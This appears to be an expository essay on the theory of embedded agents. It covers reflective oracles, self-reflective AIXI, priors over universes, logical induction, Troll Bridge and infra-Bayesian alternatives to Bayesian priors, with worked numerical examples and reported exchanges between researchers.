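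The proof has to deal with ties, because an agent that only estimates the values of two equally good acts could calculate forever without confirming that they are equal. Suppose the left button is worth 0.7 and the right 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent constructs a program that outputs "left" with probability ½ × (1 + 0.7 − 0.5) = 0.6, and asks the oracle whether this probability is above 1/2. The oracle answers yes, so the agent presses left. If the two values were equal, the probability would be exactly 1/2 and the oracle could give either answer, but the agent would choose well either way because the buttons would be equally good.

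They also show that some reflective oracle is *limit-computable*, meaning that a program can produce guesses that eventually approach the right answers. The program searches for consistent answers to the first question, then the first two, and so on. It expresses each answer as a probability on an increasingly fine grid, and tests the answers by running the programs the questions are about for longer each time. When it cannot extend its answers consistently, it goes back and changes an earlier one. It revises each answer only finitely many times, but it cannot determine which revision is the last.

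A reflective oracle also cannot determine in general whether a program will stop. If it could, a program could use that information to compute the probability of the oracle's answer to a question about the program itself, and then do the opposite without any randomness. The oracle could then no longer avoid contradiction by randomizing.

An agent can act badly even if its prior includes the truth. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein describe two reflective Bayesian agents who play matching pennies without knowing the game, or even that there is another player. One repeats a fixed sequence, such as heads, heads, tails, and the other always shows the same side, such as heads. In this example, the first player wins two rounds in three, and the second could do far better by breaking its habit. But each agent's prior gives a very high probability to the hypothesis that any departure from its habit will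 bring zero reward for ever. As long as the habit brings some reward, the agent keeps to it and never tests the hypothesis. The agents predict what they see more and more accurately, but they never approach an equilibrium.

*Thompson sampling* avoids this outcome. The agent draws one hypothesis at random, according to its current credences, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while before drawing again. A Bayesian agent that is 99 per cent sure a departure leads to disaster may never depart, but a Thompson sampler with the same credences acts on the other hypotheses about once in a hundred draws, and so learns whether the disaster happens. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein prove that in any computable world with several such agents, the probability that a given agent is playing a nearly best reply tends to 1. The agents need not know the game or how many others are playing.

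This theorem's standard of success is lenient because, at each step, it compares the agent's prospects with the best that any policy could achieve from the agent's present situation. If the disaster was real and the agent has caused it, no policy can do better from then on, so the agent counts as playing optimally. Thompson sampling also departs from the Bayesian rule of choosing the act with the highest expected utility, because an agent that acts on a hypothesis to which it gives a credence of 0.01 will often choose a different act.

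Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike and Taylor, return to Kalai and Lehrer's question about players who know the game and do maximize expected utility. The 2016 paper suggested that reflective oracles satisfy Kalai and Lehrer's conditions, but it didn't construct the set of strategies or prove the claim. Wyeth and colleagues do both. They also construct a single strategy within the set that gives every sequence of acts at least a fixed fraction of the probability that any other strategy in the set gives it. A player who uses this strategy as her model of each opponent will learn to predict any opponent whose strategy is in the set. If all the players do so in a known repeated game, their play approaches that of an approximate equilibrium. In matching pennies, players who care little about later rounds eventually choose heads about half the time, although no rule requires them to randomize.

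Nachbar's theorem doesn't apply to the set because the set violates his condition about deterministic strategies. The set contains a strategy that, in round t, queries the oracle about the t-th program on a list of all programs and does the opposite of what that program would probably do. Every deterministic strategy in the set is on the list, so each one differs from this strategy in at least one round.

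Foster and Young's argument fails for another reason. Their random changes to the payoffs can be any real number, but programs cannot represent most real numbers. The oracle also determines how to complete programs that never stop, and these programs influence the players' beliefs enough to make the values of heads and tails exactly equal. The equilibrium therefore depends on how the oracle sets probabilities that neither the payoffs nor the evidence determines.

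### Agents that predict their own acts

Reflective AIXI can appear in its own hypotheses, but like AIXI, it plans as if it will choose perfectly at every later step. In 2023, Elliot Catt and colleagues described an alternative called Self-AIXI, which has one mixture of hypotheses about its environment and another about its own policy. It predicts its later choices and picks the action that is best given those predictions, rather than assuming the choices will be perfect.

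"Self-Predictive Universal AI" argues that Self-AIXI comes to act like AIXI. The argument requires the agent's true policy to be among its hypotheses about itself, but the paper gives no example of a set of policies for which this holds. Wyeth and colleagues use a reflective oracle to provide one. They leave aside another assumption the argument needs, about how the agent judges courses of action it never tries.

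*Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) combines this idea with joint AIXI, which predicts its acts and percepts with one distribution. If programs with a reflective oracle replace ordinary programs, the agent's hypotheses then include its own behaviour, and the theorem on merging opinions applies. Wyeth calls the result *self-reflective AIXI*. At each step it compares its possible acts by conditioning on each, and relies on its predictions of its own behaviour after that.

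Self-reflection helps with dangers that corrupt the agent's choices. Wyeth borrows Samuel Alexander's example of a robot that cleans up after a nuclear accident. In some rooms, radiation flips bits in the robot's memory and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep going back into these rooms because it would always plan to behave properly next time. A self-reflective agent can learn that it tends to misbehave after entering such a room, and can count this against going in. Wyeth shows that in the limit this agent chooses nearly optimal acts if the corruption always has some fixed chance of producing each possible act. He concedes that under this assumption the agent explores without having to choose to.

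An agent can also doubt its future choices too much. Suppose an excellent swimmer wants to reach another island but would rather stay at home than drown. The best plan is to jump in and swim. In the swimmer's place, self-reflective AIXI might assign some probability to jumping in and then letting itself sink. If that probability is high enough, it stays on the shore and never learns that it would have swum. AIXI would jump because it assumes it will act as planned, but the same assumption would lead it to walk into the radiation.

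Wyeth tried to prove that an agent acts almost optimally if it is confident enough that it will keep choosing as it does now. He has since marked the theorem as broken and doubts that it is true as stated. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* gives a similar result. An agent that looks k steps ahead learns to predict that it will keep doing so, and planning another k steps on top of that prediction amounts to looking 2k steps ahead. Repeating this leads towards unlimited foresight. The result requires further assumptions, and for an agent that looks one step ahead, these assumptions must exclude cases like the swimmer's.

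The self-reflective agent also faces the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent becomes certain that it won't take an option and then cannot evaluate that option. The self-reflective agent's prior gives every finite history of acts and percepts some probability, so it never has to divide by zero. But if it reads its own program, its credence in some acts may become extremely small. What it then believes about the results of those acts is an open question.

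### Beliefs about whole universes

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by Alexander Meulemans and colleagues at Google, each agent has a prior over *universes*. A universe generates the agent's actions as well as its percepts, and may contain other agents that form beliefs about this one. If the prior gives the true universe positive probability, the agent's predictions of its own and other agents' actions converge to the truth.

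This condition is harder to meet than it was for AIXI, because the true universe includes the agent's policy, which depends on its prior. Changing the prior may change the agent's behaviour, and therefore which universe is the true one. The designer of an embedded agent has to find a prior that covers the universe that the prior itself helps to produce, whereas the designer of a Cartesian agent can leave the environment fixed while looking for a prior that covers it.

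Meulemans and colleagues meet the condition in two ways. The first extends reflective oracles to universes. The second replaces the oracle with a *reflective universal inductor*, a predictor that programs can consult and that also gives weight to the universes these programs generate. They prove that such a predictor exists.

A prior over universes can link what an agent is to what surrounds it. Let w(λ) be the prior weight of a universe λ, w(π) the total weight of universes in which the agent has the same policy π, and w(ν) the total weight of those with the same environment ν. The "degree of functional similarity" in the universe is

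$$S(\lambda) = \log_2 \frac{w(\lambda)}{w(\pi)\,w(\nu)}$$

Suppose an agent has one of two possible policies, and its environment is another agent with one of the same two. The prior gives a weight of 0.4 to each universe in which the policies match and 0.1 to each in which they differ, so each policy and each environment has a total weight of 0.5. The similarity is log₂(0.4/0.25), or about 0.68 bits, when the policies match, and about −1.32 bits when they differ. The average, weighted by the prior, is 0.28 bits. It would be zero if the agent's policy gave no information about its environment.

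Meulemans and colleagues prove that under a Solomonoff prior over universes the average is always positive, because similar agents take fewer bits to describe together. If one agent's program is 1,000 bits long, describing two copies of it takes those 1,000 bits plus a short instruction to reuse them, while describing two unrelated agents may take nearly 2,000. The prior gives more weight to simpler universes, and so to universes whose inhabitants resemble each other. Even before it has any evidence about other agents, an agent with this prior expects them to behave somewhat as it does.

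It is less clear how much the agent gains from this. The usual bound on its total prediction error is log₂(1/w(λ)). In a matching universe, this is 1.32 bits for the linked prior and 2 bits for a prior that treats policy and environment as independent. In the other universes, the linked prior's bound is the worse one, at 3.32 bits. The real errors may be well below the bounds, and Meulemans and colleagues point out that two such priors can make the same predictions. They prove that the linked prior predicts at least as well on average, but the average uses the linked prior's own weights. The formula also measures any dependence between policy and environment, whether or not it comes from a resemblance between agents.

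Wyeth's argument suggests that the difference between the two kinds of prior is even smaller. He argues that with a reflective oracle, the joint distribution over acts and percepts agrees with Self-AIXI's separate mixtures up to a constant factor, so each kind of agent can learn what the other assumes at the start. If he is right, the choice of prior matters most when the agent has little time to learn, such as when it meets a copy of itself only once.

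When equally powerful reasoners meet, Meulemans and colleagues have each agent treat its own acts as evidence about the acts of others, so agents that know they are copies of each other can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. Meulemans and colleagues define two kinds of equilibrium for such agents. In a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, each agent does what is best by its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its acts relate to other agents' acts, and nothing that happens contradicts those beliefs. In an *embedded equilibrium*, the agents take account of the true similarities between them. In repeated games, embedded Bayesian agents with a grain of truth approach the first kind, but they approach the second only under further conditions.

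The difference between the two kinds of equilibrium matters because agents in a subjective equilibrium may be wrong about acts they do not take. Suppose that two agents always cooperate, each because it believes the other would defect if it did. Neither ever defects, so neither finds out whether it is right. Kalai and Lehrer showed that for ordinary players of a known repeated game, such mistakes do not affect how the game is played, because some Nash equilibrium leads to the same play. This result fails when an agent's beliefs link its acts to those of others, since such beliefs can lead both agents to cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma, which is not a Nash equilibrium.

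### The price of the oracle

A reflective oracle is not computable, and nothing in known physics works like one. The limit-computable version is only a limited help. A machine could stop the search for consistent answers at any time and use its latest guesses, but there would be no way to determine how wrong they were. Two machines that stopped at different times might act on different answers, and the proofs would no longer guarantee that their beliefs are consistent with each other.

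Wyeth accepts that a theory of agents with unlimited computing power could turn out to be a "theory of nothing", because every agent in a computationally limited universe has limits. He no longer thinks the theory of AIXI can directly explain much about limited reasoners. For example, an agent as powerful as AIXI would have no use for a calculator or notepad. But he defends the idealization because some problems of embedded agents, such as radiation that corrupts their choices, have little to do with how fast they calculate.

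The agents must also share one oracle. If each had its own, each oracle would have to answer questions about programs that consult the others. Wyeth and colleagues call the shared oracle a critical assumption and find it hard to justify for separate players. They speculate that it may suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind. A lone agent can more reasonably use the same oracle to think about both itself and its surroundings, which need not contain an oracle.

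There are also many reflective oracles to choose from. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether it will output 1 with probability above 1/2, and outputs 1 only if the answer is yes. An oracle that always answers yes is consistent, since the program then outputs 1. An oracle that always answers no is also consistent, as is one that answers by tossing a fair coin. Similarly, two reflective agents who approach each other on a narrow road, and who both want to keep to the same side, do equally well if both keep left or both keep right. If they have no earlier experience to go on, the oracle may determine which side they choose. Wyeth suggests choosing a "cooperative" oracle for agents that meet their own copies, but has not worked out what that would involve.

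The choice of oracle affects what an agent can believe as well as what it does. Wyeth and colleagues note that for any probability distribution over sequences, however hard to compute, some reflective oracle lets a program generate it. All reflective oracles allow the computable distributions, but it is unknown whether they have any others in common. The Solomonoff prior also depends on an arbitrary choice, that of a universal machine, but this choice matters less as evidence accumulates. The choice of oracle does not fade in the same way, because the oracle helps determine how the agents behave and therefore what evidence they get.

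### Whether an embedded agent can be Bayesian

A Bayesian embedded agent is logically possible. A reflective agent has a prior that gives weight to worlds containing itself and its equals, updates by conditioning, and can choose the act with the highest expected utility. Demski and Garrabrant complain that AIXI has to be much bigger than its world, but a reflective agent doesn't have to be bigger than its world. It estimates the probabilities of what a program will do by querying the oracle about the program's description, without ever running the program.

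The claim is more plausible if it is limited to agents that a computer could run. The world that contradicts every prediction shows that such an agent cannot have all computable worlds in its prior. But it can be Bayesian about a smaller set of worlds. For example, the players who are unsure when their opponent will first defect need no oracle. If each has a computable prior over the round of that defection, she can compute her best reply, and her opponent's prior already includes that reply. Each is then a computable Bayesian whose prior has a grain of truth about a world that contains her equal. But because her prior is limited in this way, she cannot recognize an opponent who plays tit for tat.

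The results also support Bayesian belief better than Bayesian choice. Reflective agents whose priors include the truth learn to predict what happens to them, but those that maximize expected utility may keep bad habits forever. The agents with a general guarantee of learning to act well are those that sometimes gamble on hypotheses they think unlikely. No theorem shows that reflective Bayesian agents in an unknown world will reach an equilibrium, even if their designer chooses a less dogmatic prior.

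An embedded agent that runs on a real computer and considers a wide range of worlds must give up part of the Bayesian ideal. Infra-Bayesian agents give up the assumption that one of their hypotheses is exactly true. Logical inductors have credences that become coherent only in the limit, as they work out more of the consequences of their beliefs.

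## Updating without knowing all of logic

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates how much the probability axioms demand with the claim, φ, that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. The probability axioms require that if A implies B, an agent's credence in B is at least as high as its credence in A. If φ is true, it follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it. A coherent agent must then be at least as sure of φ as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. If φ is false, the same is true of its negation.

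*Logical omniscience* means having credence 1 in every statement that logic and arithmetic can prove, and credence 0 in every statement they can disprove. The betting argument for coherence also requires it. As Ellery Eells noted in 1990, a bookmaker who knows one logical fact that the agent doesn't can run a Dutch book against the agent. Suppose arithmetic can prove that a particular digit of a number is 7, but the agent's credence in this is 0.1. The agent will sell the bookmaker, for 10 cents, a bet that is certain to pay him $1.

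An agent that is smaller than its world cannot know all of logic. The world may contain machines that run longer calculations than the agent can, and what a program outputs on a given input is a matter of logic. These gaps in the agent's logical knowledge also affect its beliefs about physical things. To condition on an observation, the agent needs the probability that each hypothesis gives to it. When the hypothesis is a program, the agent must work out what the program does.

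Faster hardware would not let an agent compute coherent credences. A program that computed them would give 1 to every provable arithmetical statement and 0 to every disprovable one, so it could sort the provable statements from the disprovable ones. If arithmetic is consistent, no program can do this correctly in every case.

### Changing one's mind by thinking

Suppose someone asks a student whether 8,051 is prime. About one in nine numbers of this size is prime. She sees at once that 2, 3 and 5 do not divide it, which raises her credence to about 0.42. She tries 7, 11 and 13, and when none of them divides it either, her credence rises to about 0.58. Then she notices that 8,051 is 8,100 − 49, or 90² − 7², which equals 83 × 97, so her credence falls to zero.

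Someone checking possible divisors to find out whether 8,051 is prime can change her mind several times without observing anything new. Conditioning cannot describe these changes. A coherent agent has credence 1 from the start that 7 does not divide 8,051, and credence 0 that 8,051 is prime. Conditioning on something that already has probability 1 leaves every other credence as it was.

Ian Hacking and others have proposed relaxing the axioms, so that an implication constrains the student's credences only after she has proved it. Garrabrant and colleagues object that this leaves open what her credences should be before the proof. She based her credence of 0.42 on how often similar numbers are prime, but the relaxed axioms give her no reason to prefer 0.42 to 0.01.

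Scientists also learn by working out what their theories imply. Long before Einstein published general relativity, astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit did not fit Newton's theory, yet they counted the orbit as strong evidence for Einstein's. Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence, because a perfect Bayesian would already have taken the orbit into account for every possible theory.

### What the argument for conditioning assumes

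David Lewis's argument for conditioning uses bets made at two times. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.5 in E and, conditional on E, a credence of 0.6 in H, but plans to lower her credence in H to 0.4 if she learns E. A bookmaker sells her a bet for 60 cents that pays $1 if H is true, with a refund if E is false. He also sells her a bet for 10 cents that pays 20 cents if E is true. If E is false, he refunds the first bet and she loses the 10 cents she paid for the second. If E is true, she gains 10 cents on the second bet, but he then buys back the first for 40 cents, 20 less than she paid, so she again loses 10 cents overall.

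The bookmaker can guarantee his profit only because he knows what her credence in H will be if E is true. Knowing this requires a list of possible observations that includes E, and a fixed rule that takes her from each observation to new credences. She must also recognize E without error. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points out that, in the standard picture, the agent is certain to update on E if E is true and certain not to if E is false.

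Richard Jeffrey's *radical probabilism*, according to *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning*, denies that only learning certainties can justify a change of belief. Conditioning is appropriate when experience makes an agent certain of some proposition and leaves her conditional credences unchanged (*rigidity*).

Jeffrey's usual example is a piece of cloth seen by candlelight. Suppose a shopkeeper first thinks that the cloth is equally likely to be green or blue. After a glance, her credence that it is green rises to 0.8, but there is no proposition of which the glance has made her certain. Jeffrey's rule for such cases is

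$$P_{\text{new}}(H) = \sum_i P_{\text{old}}(H \mid E_i)\;P_{\text{new}}(E_i)$$

If she thinks green cloth has a 0.4 chance of selling tomorrow and blue cloth 0.9, her credence in a sale falls from 0.65 to 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.5. The rule no longer requires certainty, but it still requires rigidity, and thinking can violate that too. Before the student remembers how to factor a difference of squares, she might have a credence of 0.4 that 8,051 is prime, conditional on its being 90² − 7². Once she remembers, this conditional credence falls to zero.

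Abram Demski applies these ideas to embedded agents in his essay "Radical Probabilism" (2020), part of which is a dialogue between Jeffrey and an invented "dogmatic probabilist". The dogmatist argues that an agent can doubt the colour of the cloth and still be certain of its camera's output. Demski's Jeffrey replies that there is no clear boundary between a signal that is still arriving and one the agent has observed, because the optic nerve and every later stage of processing are noisy.

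A reader of the essay objected that some machinery must perform the update, and that the message it receives can serve as the evidence. Demski answered that the agent would then need a prior that models everything that could have distorted the message, which brings back the realizability assumption. But he admitted that he had not seen Jeffrey provide a way to do without the boundary. The reader's proposal works better for noisy cameras than for the student, who received no message.

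If an agent need not condition, something else must distinguish learning from arbitrary changes of mind. Brian Skyrms proposed the *martingale principle*, which requires an agent's credence today to equal the average credence she expects to have tomorrow. An agent with a credence of 0.5 in H may expect to move to 0.8 or 0.2 with equal probability. But if she is rightly certain that her credence will rise to 0.8, a bookmaker can buy a bet on H from her for 50 cents today and sell it back for 80 cents tomorrow. Unlike Lewis's bookmaker, he does not need a rule linking her new credence to an observation. Simon Huttegger uses Jeffrey's approach to extend the Bayesian idea of consistent learning to learners with much less information than the standard theory assumes.

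The principle still permits a great deal because, as Demski notes, any change in credences looks like a response to suitable extra evidence unless it raises a credence from zero. *Radical Probabilism Revisited* (2022) defends Jeffrey against the objection that he cannot treat probabilities as subjective and also regard some judgements as better than others. Demski thinks an agent should trust the results of a sound process of reasoning, rather than whatever it happens to believe next, but he concedes that this does not follow from the axioms. Logical induction is one precise account of such a process.

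### A market in mathematical statements

A logical inductor treats its credences as prices. Each day it sets a price between $0 and $1 for every statement in some formal language. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 75 cents represents a credence of 0.75.

A slow *deductive process* outputs theorems while the market runs. By day n, for example, it might have output every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. The reasoner must set sensible prices for statements the process has not yet reached.

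A *trader* is a program that looks for mistakes in the prices. It produces a strategy for day n within a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The strategy determines how many shares to buy or sell. These amounts must depend continuously on the prices, so a tiny change in a price cannot make a trader switch abruptly from buying to selling.

To measure a trader's success, Garrabrant and colleagues value its holdings in every *plausible world*. A plausible world on day n is any assignment of "true" and "false" that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the theorems published so far. It may contain contradictions that nobody has found yet. Let Tᵢ(P) be what the trader buys and sells on day i at the market's prices P, including the cash it pays or receives, and let Dₙ be the theorems published by day n. The trader *exploits* the market if the set

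$$\left\{\, W\!\left(\sum_{i \le n} T_i(P)\right) \;:\; n \ge 1,\;\; W \text{ a plausible world given } D_n \right\}$$

has a lower limit but no upper limit. In other words, the trader risks only a finite amount and its possible winnings grow without end.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share every day. The trader risks a few dollars until the deductive process publishes the theorem. Every share is then worth $1, and the trader gains another 50 cents each day forever. A trader can also profit from statements that have no proof. If it buys ten shares in A at 20 cents and ten in B at 30 cents, it spends $5. Once "A or B" is a theorem, the shares are worth at least $10 in every plausible world, even if the deductive process never settles which is true.

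The *logical induction criterion* requires that no trader of this kind exploits the market. It is weaker than the traditional ban on Dutch books because it does not cover bookmakers who know a fact that takes too long to calculate. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for any deductive process, some program satisfies the criterion. The program relies on the traders' orders changing continuously with prices, so that a trader who buys at a low price and sells at a high one does neither at some price in between. Each day, the program combines more of the traders into one "supertrader" and finds prices at which the supertrader has no reason to trade.

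### What a logical inductor learns

If the price of a statement kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. So every price converges. Similar arguments show that the limiting prices obey the probability axioms, with 1 for every theorem and 0 for every contradiction.

Other methods also become coherent in the limit, but the main attraction of logical induction is that it often recognizes patterns long before the deductive process can confirm them. For example, a very slow program might always output 0, 1 or 2, although no general proof of this exists. Running the program on any given n proves that its output for that n is 0, 1 or 2, but the run may take far more than n days. The logical inductor's credence on day n that this output is 0, 1 or 2 still approaches 1 as n grows. If no efficient method can predict the digits of π, the inductor's credence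 on day n that the nth digit is a 7 approaches 10 per cent.

A logical inductor can also have beliefs about its own prices. Let Kₙ be the sentence "my credence in this sentence on day n is below 1/2", a dated version of Michael Caie's sentence. As n grows, the logical inductor's credence in Kₙ on day n approaches 1/2. If the price were clearly lower, traders would profit by buying, and if it were clearly higher, they would profit by selling. The price gets so close to 1/2 that no trader can determine which side it is on. This result resembles the nearly exact self-knowledge that Christiano and his co-authors proved possible, but here a program can compute the credences.

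Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that logical inductors learn to trust their future beliefs more than their current ones. Someone with this kind of trust would adopt tomorrow's opinion about a hard calculation today if she could find out what it will be. Logicians have known since the 1930s that formal proof systems cannot have strong forms of this trust in themselves. A logical inductor avoids the obstacle because its trust is probabilistic and doesn't require proof.

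Demski explains that a logical inductor comes to trust its mathematically defined future beliefs. It does not trust its computer's output tomorrow in the same way, since a cosmic ray might corrupt the calculation. An embedded agent would therefore still have to learn that its hardware works. Two logical inductors also do not have to trust each other about statements that no proof can settle, even if one has computed for much longer.

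In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) examine the related question of when an agent's properties persist over time. Earlier work on agents that must prove their actions meet some standard ran into Löb's theorem, the result behind the five-and-ten problem. Stuart Armstrong observed that agents that reason with probabilities avoid this obstacle, but he did not prove that their properties persist. Demski and colleagues sketch basic persistence results for agents that maximize expected utility. They use several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses a whole policy from its initial point of view instead of choosing each act after updating.

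### What the criterion leaves out

The guarantees hold only in the long run, and the known bounds on how long they take are poor. Changing a logical inductor's prices on any finite number of days leaves it a logical inductor, so a machine that sets absurd prices every day for a million days has not violated the criterion. The theory gives the student no reason to think 0.42 was a better credence than 0.01 when she considered 8,051.

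Garrabrant and colleagues also describe their algorithm as impractical because it uses resources inefficiently. They chose the traders partly for convenience. Allowing only faster traders would produce a faster but less capable reasoner. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter statement of the theory, calls it a partial solution.

Even with unlimited time, a logical inductor remains uncertain about some truths. Suppose a program runs forever but the axioms cannot prove that it does. The logical inductor learns not to expect the program to stop within any period it can compute, yet its credence that the program will stop at some point never falls to zero. Likewise, it becomes confident that arithmetic proofs of any length it can compute contain no contradiction, but never becomes certain that arithmetic is consistent. No computable method can be coherent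 in the limit and also become certain of every true generalization about numbers by checking more and more instances.

Logical induction also includes no method for choosing actions, or even for choosing which statements to consider. The simplest way to build an agent from a logical inductor is to have it choose the act with the highest expected utility conditional on that act, as in evidential decision theory.

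### Troll Bridge

*Troll Bridge* presents a decision problem, based on results by Sam Eisenstat, in which this way of choosing goes wrong. An agent can cross a bridge for a payoff of 10 or stay where it is for a payoff of 0. If the agent crosses for a bad reason, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10.

In the probabilistic version, the agent is certain of everything its logic can prove. It also follows a "chicken rule" of performing any act to which it assigns zero credence. This protects it from the five-and-ten problem, because an agent with a consistent logic can then never be certain that it will not perform some act. Otherwise it picks the act with the higher expected utility, and does not cross if they tie. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule. Let S be the statement "if I cross, I get −10". The agent can reason as follows.

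1. Suppose that S has a proof, and that I cross.
2. Since I am certain of whatever has a proof, my expected utility for crossing is −10. Staying is worth 0, so I am not crossing because crossing looks better.
3. I must be crossing because of the chicken rule, so the troll blows up the bridge and I get −10.
4. Therefore, if S has a proof, S is true.
5. By Löb's theorem, S has a proof.

The agent becomes certain that crossing would be a disaster, so it does not cross. Yet if its logic is consistent, the chicken rule never takes effect, and the bridge would have held. The agent cannot prove that its logic is consistent, so a little doubt is reasonable. But it is not weighing a small risk against a large gain, because it would refuse to cross even if the explosion meant a loss of only a millionth of a unit.

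One reader thought the reasoning was sane, arguing that an agent that crosses must have concluded that crossing is safe, and that if only an inconsistent agent could conclude this, the bridge will blow up. Demski replied with an example from chess, in which a player sees that moving her queen into danger forces checkmate in four moves. She then reasons that only poor players put their queens in danger and that a poor player would bungle the next moves, and concludes that she should not move the queen. Her conclusion depends on treating the move as a sign of incompetence before she has worked out whether it is good.

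Another reader suggested that the agent's reasoning would be correct for an observer who knew the agent's program and saw it start to cross. That observer should expect an explosion, but the agent itself should ask what its crossing would cause. Demski agreed that this was the problem. An embedded agent can study its own program as an observer would, and evidential reasoning does not separate the two points of view.

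Experience may not help either. Suppose an agent that uses logical induction faces the problem repeatedly and sometimes crosses at random, and the troll punishes random crossings too. According to *Troll Bridge*, the agent may cross successfully for a long time, then find the proof and stop. The post omits the details of this case, and a commenter doubted that Löb's theorem applies to an agent that can find only finitely many proofs. The argument is therefore less secure for logical inductors than for logically omniscient agents. An ordinary reinforcement learner, which learns from rewards without proving anything, can keep crossing if it starts out optimistic enough.

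### Does infra-Bayesianism need to respect logic?

In 2021, Demski discussed Troll Bridge in a post on counterfactuals and compared logical induction with infra-Bayesianism, a theory in which an agent has a set of probability distributions instead of one. He wrote that solving Troll Bridge meaningfully requires an agent to "respect logic", and that infra-Bayesianism does not do this. Vanessa Kosoy, who developed infra-Bayesianism with Alexander Appel, asked for a specific toy scenario in which an infra-Bayesian agent would fail for this reason.

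Demski said it is hard even to pose an interesting version of Troll Bridge for an agent that does not respect logic. An agent respects logic, in his sense, if it gives probability 1 to logical truths, or 0 to contradictions, at least when the proofs are short enough. He thought it quite plausible that infra-Bayesian agents would cope with such problems by discarding the hypotheses that do badly. But their success would not explain what correct reasoning about the bridge looks like, and he wanted a theory that represents that reasoning. Kosoy suggested studying the problem with an infra-Bayesian form of modal logic, but did not know what the result would be.

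Kosoy questioned the foundation of logical induction, asking why an agent should care about traders who could exploit its beliefs if nobody in its environment can make those trades. In her view, standards for belief should come from standards for successful action. Demski accepted this as a weakness, but he thought the many attractive properties that follow from the betting criterion count strongly in its favour.

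Kosoy's approach to logical uncertainty, Turing RL, treats the results of computations as observations. The student's failed attempt to divide 8,051 by 7 would then be evidence after all, and she could update on it by a fixed rule. Demski replied that representing a reasoner's thoughts this way might take far more computation than the reasoning itself. Kosoy agreed that it would take a lot of computation if every hypothesis were an opaque program, and proposed using such programs only as parts of more transparent hypotheses. Demski suspected that a broader theory could contain both approaches, perhaps as a market with separate prices for buying and selling the same bet, but he did not know what form it would take.

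## Replacing one prior with a set of possibilities

Kosoy abandoned Bayesianism mainly because of the prior. In an interview on the podcast AXRP, she said that Bayesian agents have "a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity". An agent with limited computing power can use only hypotheses it is able to compute. It is certain that one of them is true, so it is also certain that the world is easy to compute. That belief is almost certainly false, and no evidence can correct it.

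### Why the true world is missing from the prior

Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, uses *irreflexivity* for the principle that an agent cannot specify a hypothesis more computationally complex than itself. A world that contains the agent also contains other things, so an exact model of that world would have to do all the agent's computing and more. The agent's prior must therefore leave out the true world. The same applies to an agent that changes its own program, since it needs a model of itself, and to one that meets a good predictor. If a being called Omega can model Bob perfectly, Bob cannot model Omega equally well, because his model of Omega would have to contain a perfect model of himself.

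Kosoy supports the principle with two arguments. One is that nobody can reliably tell you what you will do, since you might hear the prediction and do the opposite. The other is that an agent has to compute with all its hypotheses, so each one must be less complex than the agent.

These arguments don't apply to every agent. The players who were unsure when their opponent would first defect could include each other's real strategies in their priors, because an agent's behaviour can be much simpler than the process that produces it. A strategy such as "defect in round 9" takes almost no computation to carry out, however much went into choosing it. Irreflexivity is more convincing when the other inhabitants of the world can't be described so simply. Reflective oracles would keep the true world in the prior even then, but Kosoy considers them fragile because the agents must agree in advance on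 which oracle to use.

### What a false prior costs

A prior that excludes the truth may do little harm. Suppose an agent watches a series of coin tosses and assumes that they are independent, with an unknown bias that is equally likely to have any value from 0 to 1. After h heads in n tosses, its credence that the next toss will be heads is

$$\frac{h+1}{n+2}$$

This is Laplace's rule of succession. If the coin has a fixed bias, the agent's credence approaches it. If the tosses alternate between heads and tails, the agent's credence approaches 1/2. The agent never notices the pattern, but 1/2 is the best approximation its hypotheses allow.

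Gelb's third sequence is one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails, and so on, with the runs doubling in length. Just before the eight tails, the agent has seen five heads in seven tosses, so its credence in heads is 6/9. It therefore favours the wrong side for the first three tosses of that run, the first five of the next run (16 heads), and the first eleven of the one after that (32 tails). Its credence in heads swings between about one third and two thirds forever.

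A person would soon see the pattern, but the agent can't, because every hypothesis in its prior treats the tosses as independent. Its predictions depend only on how many heads it has seen, not on their order. It still predicts nearly as well as the best hypothesis in its prior, as Bayesian agents generally do, but no fixed bias predicts this sequence well, so the agent predicts it poorly too.

### Learning without simulating the truth

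A reader of Gelb's essay doubted that an agent has to simulate the truth to learn it. He gave an example using graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. An unknown function gives every graph a number. The learner knows that this number is either the size of the largest set of points that are all joined to one another, or the size of the largest set in which no two are joined. Computer scientists know of no efficient way to calculate either number in general. But a learner that can choose which graphs to ask about needs only one question. It asks for the number of a graph with n points, all joined to one another. If the answer is n, the first hypothesis is true, and if the answer is 1, the second is. The reader concluded that the difficulty of learning depends on the whole collection of hypotheses, not on how hard each one is to compute.

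Kosoy accepted the example but thought it mostly irrelevant. Engineers build learning systems because they don't know most of the information the system needs, or because writing it all down would take too long. The system's hypotheses must therefore be very broad. She found it extremely implausible that anyone could specify a set of hypotheses that is feasible to learn and contains an exact description of the universe.

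The example also shows only that the learner can *identify* the true hypothesis. The learner still cannot calculate the number for a large, irregular graph. An agent that needs predictions to choose may gain little from knowing which hypothesis is correct if that hypothesis is uncomputable or requires more computation than the agent can perform.

### Sets of probabilities

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe one aspect of the world and leave the rest open. Kosoy gives the example of an endless sequence of bits in which every odd-numbered bit is 0. Her hypothesis is the set of all probability distributions that give this pattern a probability of 1, whatever they imply about the even-numbered bits.

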